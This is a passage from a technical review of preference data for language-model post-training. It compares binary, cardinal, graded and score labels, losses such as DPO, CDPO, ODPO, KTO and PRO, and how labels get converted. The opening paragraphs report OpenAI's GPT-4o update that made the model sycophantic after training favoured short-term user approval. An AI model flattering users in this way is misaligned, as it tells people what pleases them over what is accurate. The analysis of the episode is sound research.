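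The tests before launch missed the problem, partly because some of them relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage, all of which seemed to favour it. The launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the signals from users were positive. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

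The episode is not conclusive evidence against binary labels. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned the clicks into a reward, or how much of the change came from them. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company says only that each "may have played a part". Users who like agreeable answers would probably also pick them in a comparison, as the side-by-side results before launch suggest.

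## Recording how much better one response is

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so a response that corrects dangerous medical advice counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this can make training produce the wrong model, however many comparisons the developer collects.

Suppose two versions of a model differ on three prompts. Version 1 corrects the medical advice on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Version 2 has better wording on the other two, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2. Version 2 wins two prompts out of three, but version 1 is better overall by 99.6. If the correction were worth only 0.3, version 2 would be better overall, but the three comparisons would be the same.

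Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always select the model that the developer prefers from a limited set. Their proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 has the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 has the better response to the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their datasets are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

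### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on a trade-off between prompts. If the set also included a model with the better response to both prompts, the comparisons would be enough to find it. Real training probably does involve trade-offs, since a model has limited capacity and the KL penalty limits how far it can move in total. Whitfill and Slocum looked for these trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. Some of those increases may come from wrong labels or poor generalization rather than trade-offs.

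The theorem also assumes a single developer who would always give the same answer to the same question. As a worst-case result, it proves that every algorithm fails for some preferences, but not that such preferences are common or that the selected model is much worse.

The prompt offset doesn't matter here, because it adds the same amount to every model's total. The missing information is the size of the gaps between responses, on a scale that all prompts share.

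Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that training on comparisons that don't record how much better one response is can produce a much worse model. They treat training as a choice of which existing strategy a model applies to each prompt. For any pretrained model and any algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there are values for which the best achievable model beats the one the algorithm selects by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

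Counting wins is especially likely to undervalue a strategy that does well on every prompt but is never the best. For example, suppose a model must use one strategy for three prompts. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on each. C has the highest total, 2.7, but is never the best on any prompt. In pairwise comparisons, A wins four out of six and C wins three, so a method that counts wins picks A, whose total is only 2. The paper suggests that reasoning with a lot of backtracking is undervalued in this way, because it is reliable but often looks worse than a clean, direct answer.

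### Measuring gaps by how often choices are reversed

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward between two responses affects only how often annotators choose the weaker one, so one label per pair can't reveal the gap's size. A reward model can recover some of this information by pooling similar pairs, if annotators split on one type of difference and agree on another. But large gaps are hard to tell apart, because a thousand annotators would usually all choose the better response whether the gap was 8 or 100. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that even many comparisons may not reveal the gaps if they come from users with differing preferences who each provide as few as one comparison.

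Whitfill and Slocum raise the more basic objection that the share of people who choose a response doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one. Bradley-Terry would give both improvements a similarly large gap.

### Willingness to pay as a label

Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask annotators to express in money how much better one response is. The annotator picks the better of two responses, then enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. No money changes hands. For part of the data, annotators instead value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

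For the CardinalPrefs dataset, five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They recorded how much better the preferred response was as a number. One annotator gave 6.34 to a pair in which a proper list of data structures beat a response that consisted only of "#NAME?". A pair with two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13. The annotators reported anecdotally that comparisons with an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than plain ones.

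To train a reward model on a recorded amount $g$, Whitfill and Slocum use the squared error of the reward gap:

$$\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-g\big)^2.$$

Replacing the rewards with the policy's implicit rewards gives a version without a reward model, Cardinal DPO (CDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}=\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-g\big)^2.$$

The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. The loss resembles IPO's, except that CDPO takes each pair's target gap from its label instead of using the same target for every pair. With recorded gaps of 3.0 for A over D and 0.5 for B over C, CDPO's targets are exactly the gaps of the best policy, and one label per pair is enough.

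According to a second theorem, training a reward model on accurate amounts for every pair and then maximizing reward always leads to the preferred model. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to annotators however much they have already spent.

### Results with CardinalPrefs

On held-out pairs, CDPO's reward gaps had a 56% lower squared error than DPO's when compared with the recorded amounts. The amounts therefore contain something a model can learn. But CDPO trains on them and DPO doesn't, so the result is weak evidence that CDPO produces a better policy.

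The next experiment involved no language model training. Annotators compared responses to three prompts, gave amounts, and then chose between two imaginary models that differed only on those prompts. CDPO's loss favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO's in 83.3%. The two losses disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the annotator was indifferent in 12 of these, and that CDPO's loss favoured the preferred model in 32 of the other 36 and DPO's in 4. Knowing only which response won was therefore usually enough, and the amounts mostly helped when it wasn't. The researchers piloted several versions and chose this design because its results looked promising, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated.

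They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by a reward model. They gave CDPO the size of the reward gap in each pair, and gave DPO only the winner. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and its reward after 2,000 steps was higher than DPO's after 14,000. This shows how much exact gaps help when the labels and the test come from the same source, which is never true of human labels.

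The last experiment used the human amounts. The first five rows show how often the policy's implicit rewards put the preferred response first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which improvements were important, substantive or stylistic:

| Measure (%) | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
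| Substantive improvements only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Stylistic improvements only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO does better on important pairs and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both methods are close to chance on the full set, and the paper's reported 55% improvement on Arena-Hard is a rise of 2.1 points. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO put the preferred response first 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Scores on three factual and academic benchmarks hardly differed.

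### How far to trust the amounts

Amounts may be noisier than choices, and researchers usually collect comparisons to avoid such noise. In a small check, Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% agreement between annotators, which is typical for plain comparisons, but they don't report how closely the amounts matched. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot. If so, a precise amount could give a false impression of certainty. Squared error makes noisy amounts more harmful, because a single target mistyped as 500 instead of 50 can outweigh hundreds of ordinary pairs.

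People also value money differently. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a generous annotator doesn't count for more. This works if all annotators see a similar mix of pairs, but if one judges medical answers and another judges jokes, the division makes the two sets look equally important. An annotator might also pay little to prevent harm to someone else, even though the developer would care a great deal about it. The payments are also imaginary, and although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found stated and real amounts to be broadly similar, that research wasn't about chatbot responses.

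Ratings on a short graded scale are more familiar, but the steps may not be even. A response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1, and the step from "slightly better" to "better" may be smaller than the step from "better" to "much better". One option is to use money, which has a meaningful scale, at least in principle. The other is to keep the grades and estimate the distance between them.

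### Grades with learned thresholds

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) codes each grade as a number between 0 and 1, so that "slightly better" falls between a tie and a clear win. Merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information, and binary labels cannot record ties. If the numbers are right on average, finer grades provably help a reward model generalize. However, someone has to choose the numbers. One earlier method treats "significantly better" as a 95% chance of winning and "slightly better" as 75%, which implies reward gaps of 2.9 and 1.1.

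Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the distances from the data instead. They place thresholds along the scale of reward gaps, and each grade covers the stretch between two neighbours. If the reward model gives a gap of $d$, the probability of a grade between thresholds $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ is

$$\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d).$$

Suppose that "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 2, "much better" covers everything above 2, and "about equal" lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For two pairs from the running example, the probabilities are:

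| Grade | A against D (gap 3.0) | B against C (gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First much better | 73% | 18% |
| First slightly better | 19% | 32% |
| About equal | 5% | 23% |
| Second better | 3% | 27% |

An annotator is four times as likely to choose "much better" for the first pair as for the second. In a plain comparison, the first response wins 95% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second, a ratio of only about 1.5. A single grade therefore gives much more evidence about the size of the gap between two responses than a single win does.

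Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. If the model fits every grade, doubling all rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further, so they could grow without limit. The researchers therefore add a penalty on large thresholds.

They tested the method with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in 7 of 12 cases when compared with older losses with fixed settings, including scaled Bradley-Terry. In the other five, at least one older loss scored higher, though not always the same one. That lead is less consistent than the abstract suggests. The best evidence for learned thresholds comes from a test in which they shifted every label by one grade, as a careless annotator might. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels.

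The method's mistakes were also smaller. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average reward gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. Some of that reduction may only reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on the thresholds also discourages large rewards.

### Offsets and rating gaps in DPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, bring strength into DPO by subtracting an offset from the implicit reward gap, as the margin loss does for reward models:

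$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta\big).$$

This offset $\Delta$ belongs to a pair and has nothing to do with the prompt offset. In most tests, $\Delta$ was the logarithm of the gap between two scores, so it was negative for gaps below 1. The strength of the first training step then depends on the recorded gap as follows:

| Recorded gap | DPO | ODPO | CDPO |
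|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 200 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate can rescale each loss. For one gain of 100 and two of 0.2, DPO's combined push for the two small gains is twice its push for the large one. ODPO's push for the large gain is about 3 times its combined push for the small ones, and CDPO's is 250 times. A wildly wrong amount therefore affects ODPO much less than CDPO, but ODPO also loses most of the difference between a serious error and a merely noticeable one.

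Amini and colleagues took ODPO's gaps from a sentiment classifier, a toxicity classifier and human scores from 1 to 7, although Whitfill and Slocum describe them as coming from a reward model trained on comparisons. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half while DPO barely changed it, though DPO came closer with 10,000. The benefit was less clear on summaries, which used the human scores. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries in 48% to 62% of cases, depending on how randomly the models generated text. With 100 test prompts, only the highest of the five results is clearly above half.

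Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, developed two related methods. RDPO has the same form as ODPO, with an offset proportional to the rating gap. ML-RDPO adds CDPO's squared error to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(g-d)^2}{2V},$$

where $d$ is the implicit reward gap, $g$ the rating gap and $V$ the assumed variance of the ratings. For a rating gap of 0.5, the loss is lowest at $d=0.81$ if $V=1$ and at $d=0.504$ if $V=0.01$. The researchers used 0.01, so the ratings mostly determined the target. If a pair has no rating, the second term drops out, and ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

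They also prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed. The known guarantees for comparisons alone worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows, while the guarantee with ratings worsens much more slowly. The exponential worsening fits the fact that people rarely reverse their choice when the gap in reward between two responses is large.

The experiments used GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two chat benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. The squared error on its own, which the paper calls Distilled DPO, did worse than RDPO in all six, so it may be a mistake to discard the record of which response won. To test the effect of bad ratings, the researchers swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs. The results hardly changed with a small offset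 but deteriorated quickly with one four times as large.

### Desirability and strength in one loss

A gap of 1 point could separate two good responses or two bad ones, and none of these losses can tell the difference. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to future work. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, use them in a loss with three terms:

$$-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\gamma\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\eta\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

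The first term raises the probability of the better response, the second widens the gap between the two, and the third lowers the probability of the worse one. (The rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ come from the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model.) The two scores set the weights. On UltraFeedback, a score of at least 7 out of 10 makes a response "accepted", and a score below 4 makes it "rejected". Here are three of the nine categories:

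| Pair | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rejected | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third rows use information that a comparison lacks. On the harder prompt, where all four answers contain a serious error, DPO would still raise A relative to D. If the scores put both in the rejected group, DPL would only push D down. DPL therefore uses a coarse form of the prompt offset, and its loss is partly pointwise. As written, the third term has almost no effect on a long response, because the response's total probability is already close to zero. A practical version would need to work with individual tokens or an average over them.

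Using a small Phi-3 model, Nath and colleagues report better results than KTO and two pairwise losses that don't use a reference model, but they didn't compare against DPO. They chose the thresholds and weights by hand after a limited search. The thresholds also bring back the problem of binary labels on a smaller scale. A pair scored 7 and 6.9 falls into a different category from one scored 7 and 7, so a difference of a tenth of a point is enough to switch on the comparison term.

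## Converting one kind of label into another

Developers often convert labels because the kind they have doesn't fit the loss they want to use. For example, they may have scores and want to run DPO, or have comparisons and want to run KTO. Most conversions discard something the annotator recorded, and several add a judgement that no annotator made.

### Splitting comparisons into binary labels

To train KTO on comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. In the four-response example, A ≻ B makes B undesirable and B ≻ C makes it desirable. Splitting all six comparisons gives twelve labels:

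| Response | Desirable labels | Undesirable labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

With all six comparisons present, the contradictions do little harm at first. Every label pushes equally hard at the start of training, so the labels for A, B, C and D add up to pushes of +3, +1, −1 and −3, the same proportions as in DPO's first step on the six pairs. Later, KTO keeps pushing B up, though less strongly than A, because B's two desirable labels outweigh its undesirable one at any log-ratio. DPO continues to train the model to prefer A to B.

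Many datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so a response never receives opposing labels that cancel out. Its label depends on which response it was compared with. B, the second-best of four responses, is labeled undesirable if the dataset records only A ≻ B, and desirable if it records only B ≻ C.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect a more careful way of splitting pairs to work better, but they leave it to future work. They also trained KTO on only one response per prompt. On UltraFeedback, this halved the data and lowered accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 53.5% to 50.0%. On the OpenAssistant dataset, it removed 72% of the data, and the win rate against the reference answers fell from 65.2% to 63.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

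### Turning scores into comparisons

Converting exact scores into pairs gives all six comparisons in the right order but discards the prompt offset and the gaps between scores. But real scores come in steps. If an annotator uses whole numbers and rounds C's 0.5 up to 1, B and C tie, and the standard DPO loss has no label for a tie.

When two responses get the same rating, the simplest option is to drop the pair, though this can waste a lot of data. In the experiment by Bansal, Dang and Grover, people's ratings tied for 41% of pairs, and direct comparison produced a winner in two thirds of those. Breaking ties at random keeps the pairs but makes up preferences, so DPO trains the model to favor one of two responses that the annotator scored equally.

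The developer can also enter a tied pair twice, once in each order. If $d$ is the implicit reward of B minus that of C, the combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d=0$. DPO then holds the odds of B over C where the reference model had them. That isn't the same as making the two equally likely. If the reference model writes B ten times as often as C, this label teaches the policy to keep doing so.

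Converted pairs also don't show which gaps were small, which matters most when the scores are noisy. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, A outscores D 98% of the time, but B outscores C only 64% of the time, so more than a third of the B–C comparisons come out backwards. Some developers require a minimum gap between paired responses. With exact scores, a minimum of 1 point would remove only B ≻ C, but the policy would then get no direct training on close calls.

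Zephyr's rule for turning UltraFeedback's scores into DPO pairs matches the top response with a random one of the other three, so half of the scored responses go unused. A response that comes second can appear only as the rejected one. If two responses tie for the top score, one becomes the preferred response and the other may be drawn as the rejected one.

Guo and colleagues followed the same rule and then split the pairs to make a binary dataset. In the running example, this labels B undesirable whenever the rule draws it as the rejected response, even though B's score of 1.0 is above a cutoff of 0.75. Labelling the responses directly from their original scores would have avoided this.

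### Cutting scores at a threshold

To go straight from scores to binary labels, a developer picks a threshold, either one for the whole dataset or one for each prompt. Here are both rules applied to the first prompt and to the harder one, where every reward is 3 lower:

| Threshold | First prompt | Harder prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 everywhere | A and B desirable | None desirable |
| Each prompt's average score | A and B desirable | A and B desirable |

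The per-prompt threshold removes the prompt offset, but it labels two answers desirable even though each contains a serious error. It also gives every prompt both desirable and undesirable answers, unless all the prompt's scores are equal. This reduces the mismatch in subject between good and bad examples that BCO corrects with weights. A developer who wants the policy to move away from everything it now writes on the harder prompt needs the dataset-wide threshold.

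Both thresholds discard the gaps between scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest recovering some of this information by giving extreme scores more weight in the loss. If the weight is the distance from the cut at 0.75, A gets 1.25, B and C get 0.25 each, and D gets 1.75. Errors near the cut then have less effect. An annotator who gives C 0.8 instead of 0.5 still flips its label, but the wrong label has a weight of only 0.05.

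### Pairing binary labels

Some labels are binary from the start, such as whether a program passes or fails its tests. DPO trains on pairs, so it can use these labels only for prompts with at least one response that passes and one that fails. If $k$ of a prompt's $n$ responses pass, pairing each of them with each failing response gives $k(n-k)$ pairs.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts twice each, and every answer independently has a 90% chance of passing. A prompt has one pass and one failure with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%:

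| Outcome | Prompts | Passing responses | Failing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 810 | 1,620 | 0 |
| One passes | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Both fail | 10 | 0 | 20 |

DPO can train on 360 of the 2,000 responses, and KTO on all of them. KTO's advantage is smaller than it looks, because DPO's 180 pairs already contain 180 of the 200 failures. Nearly all the responses DPO leaves out are correct answers to prompts the model can already handle.

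This changes if prompts differ in difficulty, as they do in practice. With an average pass rate of 90%, at most 18% of prompts are mixed, and the share falls as the pass rates spread apart. In the extreme case, the model always passes 900 prompts and always fails 100. DPO then has no pairs and can't use any of the 200 failures, which come from the prompts where the model needs training.

Sampling more responses per prompt makes it more likely that at least one passes and one fails. If each response independently has a 90% chance of passing, eight responses will include both a pass and a failure for 57% of prompts. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight programs for each coding problem, tested them, and kept at most one that passed and one that failed. For the smallest of their three models, this left 6,379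 programs, alongside 5,018 reference solutions. If there was one reference solution per problem, at least 27% of the problems had both a pass and a failure.

DPO and KTO apply a whole program's label to every token in it, which is another conversion. If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, training on the label "fail" pushes down the probability of all four. Nechnech and colleagues therefore wrote tests to label individual functions. To check that these labels identified the real faults, they replaced the functions that had failed in failing programs with correct versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

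They also tried labels from an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, in place of the function tests. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but on only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it called nearly half of the working functions faulty. Training on its labels gave worse results than training on the test labels.

### What training libraries accept

Training libraries accept labels only in certain formats, so they affect which conversions developers make. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the formats are:

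| Training method | Fields in each example |
|---|---|
| DPO | Prompt, chosen response, rejected response |
| KTO | Prompt, response, and a label of true or false |
| Reward model | Chosen and rejected responses, with or without a separate prompt |

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* illustrates its format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* uses the same prompt with the response "blue" and the label "true". If a developer supplies pairs instead, the KTO trainer splits them automatically, so a developer can use the naive split without having chosen it. In theory the data should include both labels, but the manual says that some users have trained successfully on only one kind. It advises a cautious learning rate for users with only rejected responses.

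Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* describes the reward-model format, which uses pairs as DPO does. These formats have no field for a tie or a ranked list. An older version of the Hugging Face manual allowed an extra margin column, which could record how much better the chosen response was.

Often the data has already been converted before a developer loads it. Hugging Face uses the same paired version of UltraFeedback in its examples for DPO and for reward models, and the EasyDeL library's guide, *Reward Model Training*, uses it too. A developer who copies these examples starts from pairs and may never look at the four scores used to make each pair.

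Paired data can also be used with losses that have a separate term for each response, such as BCO and NCA, which the DPO trainer offers. Another option, APO, has two versions. One raises the likelihood of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones, which suits a model whose own answers are worse than the chosen ones. The other lowers both, the rejected ones more, and suits a model whose answers are already better than the chosen ones. Comparisons can't show which case applies, so the developer has to make that judgement of absolute quality once for the whole dataset.

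The trainer has a version of DPO for unreliable labels, in which the developer sets the probability that a label is reversed. This too is one number for the whole dataset, so it treats B ≻ C and A ≻ D as equally likely to be reversed.

### DPO as a pointwise loss

The naive split turns out to be one half of an exact one. For a comparison with implicit reward gap $d=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, the DPO loss can be rewritten as

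$$-\log\sigma(d)=-\tfrac12\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)+\tfrac12\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\Big[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)\Big].$$

This follows because $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$. At $d=1$, for example, the first two terms sum to −0.5 and the bracket equals 0.813, so the DPO loss is 0.313.

The first two terms are pointwise. They label the chosen response +½ and the rejected one −½, as the split for KTO labels one desirable and the other undesirable. Swapping the two responses leaves the bracket unchanged, so it doesn't depend on which one won. The bracket is half the loss for a tie, and it pulls the gap towards zero. DPO is therefore a pointwise loss on split labels plus a regulariser that needs both responses but no label.

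Guo and colleagues proved this for the full DPO loss. If $\mu$ is the distribution from which the responses come, DPO has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))\big)\Big].$$

The score $s(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats another response drawn from $\mu$, minus one half. The KL divergence is between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$. It is zero when the two implicit rewards are equal.

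Only $s(y)$ depends on the labels, and it is a single number for each response, so other kinds of label can supply it. For binary labels and scores, Guo and colleagues use each response's label minus the average label. With the perfect annotator, the example responses get these values:

| Label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six comparisons | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Binary, cut at 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
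| Scores | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.125 | −1.625 |

Subtracting the average removes the prompt offset. On the harder prompt, the first and third rows stay the same, but every value in the second row becomes zero because all four binary labels are now undesirable and so equal the average. The label for a prompt with a single response would also become zero if the average covered only that prompt. Such a label is useful only if the average also covers other prompts, but subtracting that average doesn't remove the offset.

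The regulariser needs no labels, so it can include responses that nobody judged. PRO includes them by combining them into one large response. The theory behind PRO also gives ties a definite meaning. At the optimum, a response gains probability relative to the unjudged responses if its score is positive, loses it if its score is negative, and changes by the same factor as they do if its score is zero.

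PRO adds a coefficient, $\alpha$, that sets the strength of the regulariser. If $\alpha$ is too small, the loss may have no minimum, and training could push some probabilities towards zero indefinitely. For comparisons, one choice of $\alpha$ makes PRO equivalent to DPO with extra data, in which every judged response ties with the combined remainder. In that case PRO also uses labels that no annotator gave, although a tie with the remainder is a weaker assumption than a label of good or bad.

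### What the PRO experiments found

To test the method on different labels, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, once with pairs and once with the same pairs split into binary labels. They tried a range of $\beta$ values for each method and reported the best results. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and results on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

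| Method and labels | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 43.45 |
| KTO, split pairs | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 41.00 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 43.81 |
| PRO, split pairs | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 42.72 |

The two versions of PRO scored almost the same, so splitting the pairs did little or no harm with this loss. Both did better than DPO and KTO on most of these tests, but the table has no margins of error.

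A second experiment used Pythia-6.9B and about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method, DPO's responses grew much longer during training while its win rate fell sharply. The average length of KTO's responses also rose, from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Both versions of PRO stayed roughly steady. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, had instructions to value conciseness, so longer answers were bound to lower win rates somewhat. The common $\beta$ may also have suited some methods better than others.

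Guo and colleagues then discarded 99% of the desirable responses from this dataset, which left most prompts with a single undesirable response and nothing to pair it with. PRO's win rate was at first only 5.6%, and the model produced repeated, meaningless text. Raising $\beta$ didn't fix this, but raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the full dataset. The lead over the full dataset may come from the extra tuning, since 17.5 was the best of four settings. KTO, which has no equivalent of $\alpha$, reached 22.6% on the reduced data. Discarding 99% of the undesirable responses instead did far less damage, with PRO at 48.9% and KTO at 48.3% before any further tuning.

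The usual way to turn UltraFeedback into pairs is to keep the best of the four responses to each prompt and a random other. Guo and colleagues trained PRO on the scores of those two responses, and then on the scores of all four. With four, the TruthfulQA score rose from 45.90 to 49.45 and the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.80 to 32.81, while scores on IFEval and a science exam benchmark hardly changed. NCA also improved with four responses, by 2.3 points on TruthfulQA and less elsewhere. The two responses that the usual pairing rule discards therefore seem worth keeping when the loss can use them.

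## Pairwise and pointwise losses compared on the same data

Researchers can train DPO and KTO on the same judgements by splitting comparisons into binary labels, then test which gives the better policy. In comparisons published in 2024, KTO usually matched or beat DPO, but a later study with more tuning found that pairwise losses beat pointwise ones on several models.

### KTO and DPO in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models from two older families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7, 13 and 30 billion). GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every model size. When preference training started from the pretrained model without SFT, KTO scored higher than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models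 showed no significant difference.

Without SFT, DPO made answers much longer, and they often rambled or included made-up turns of the conversation. KTO kept the length roughly constant. The two larger Llama models performed as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO.

Another experiment started from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on the synthetic conversations of UltraChat. Each method made one pass through UltraFeedback:

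| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| TyDi QA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

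In the last column, KTO was trained on only half as many responses as DPO and still led it by 10 points on GSM8K. Every GSM8K score in the experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. If so, KTO's score of 53.5 puts it 27 problems ahead of DPO, which is hard to attribute to chance, while its drop from 53.5 to 50.0 is only seven problems. KTO also lost about 5 points on TyDi QA, so its advantage wasn't general.

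Human raters favoured KTO over DPO more strongly than GPT-4 did. In a test with Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant prompts, the human raters preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's own answer 72.9% of the time, and DPO's answer 62.1% of the time. For GPT-4, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%. With 214 comparisons for each method, the difference between KTO and DPO was statistically significant only in the human ratings.

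The training settings could have hurt either method. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained both with DPO's usual learning rate and $\beta=0.1$. They recommend a learning rate ten times higher for KTO on models of about 8 billion parameters, so KTO probably could have done better. DPO probably could have too, because later searches found that much lower values of $\beta$ work best for it.

### Eight losses with a common training procedure

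Published losses are hard to compare because their inventors use different SFT stages and tune with different amounts of effort. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore tested eight losses using the same procedure. For chat, they ran SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained with each loss for one pass through about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total.

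The losses differ in shape and in how they score a response:

| Losses | Shape | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Average log-probability per token, without a reference model |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Log-odds |
| APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Log-ratio |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Log-odds |

The log-odds score is $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the response's probability adjusted for length. ORPO and ASFT both use it, so they differ only in shape:

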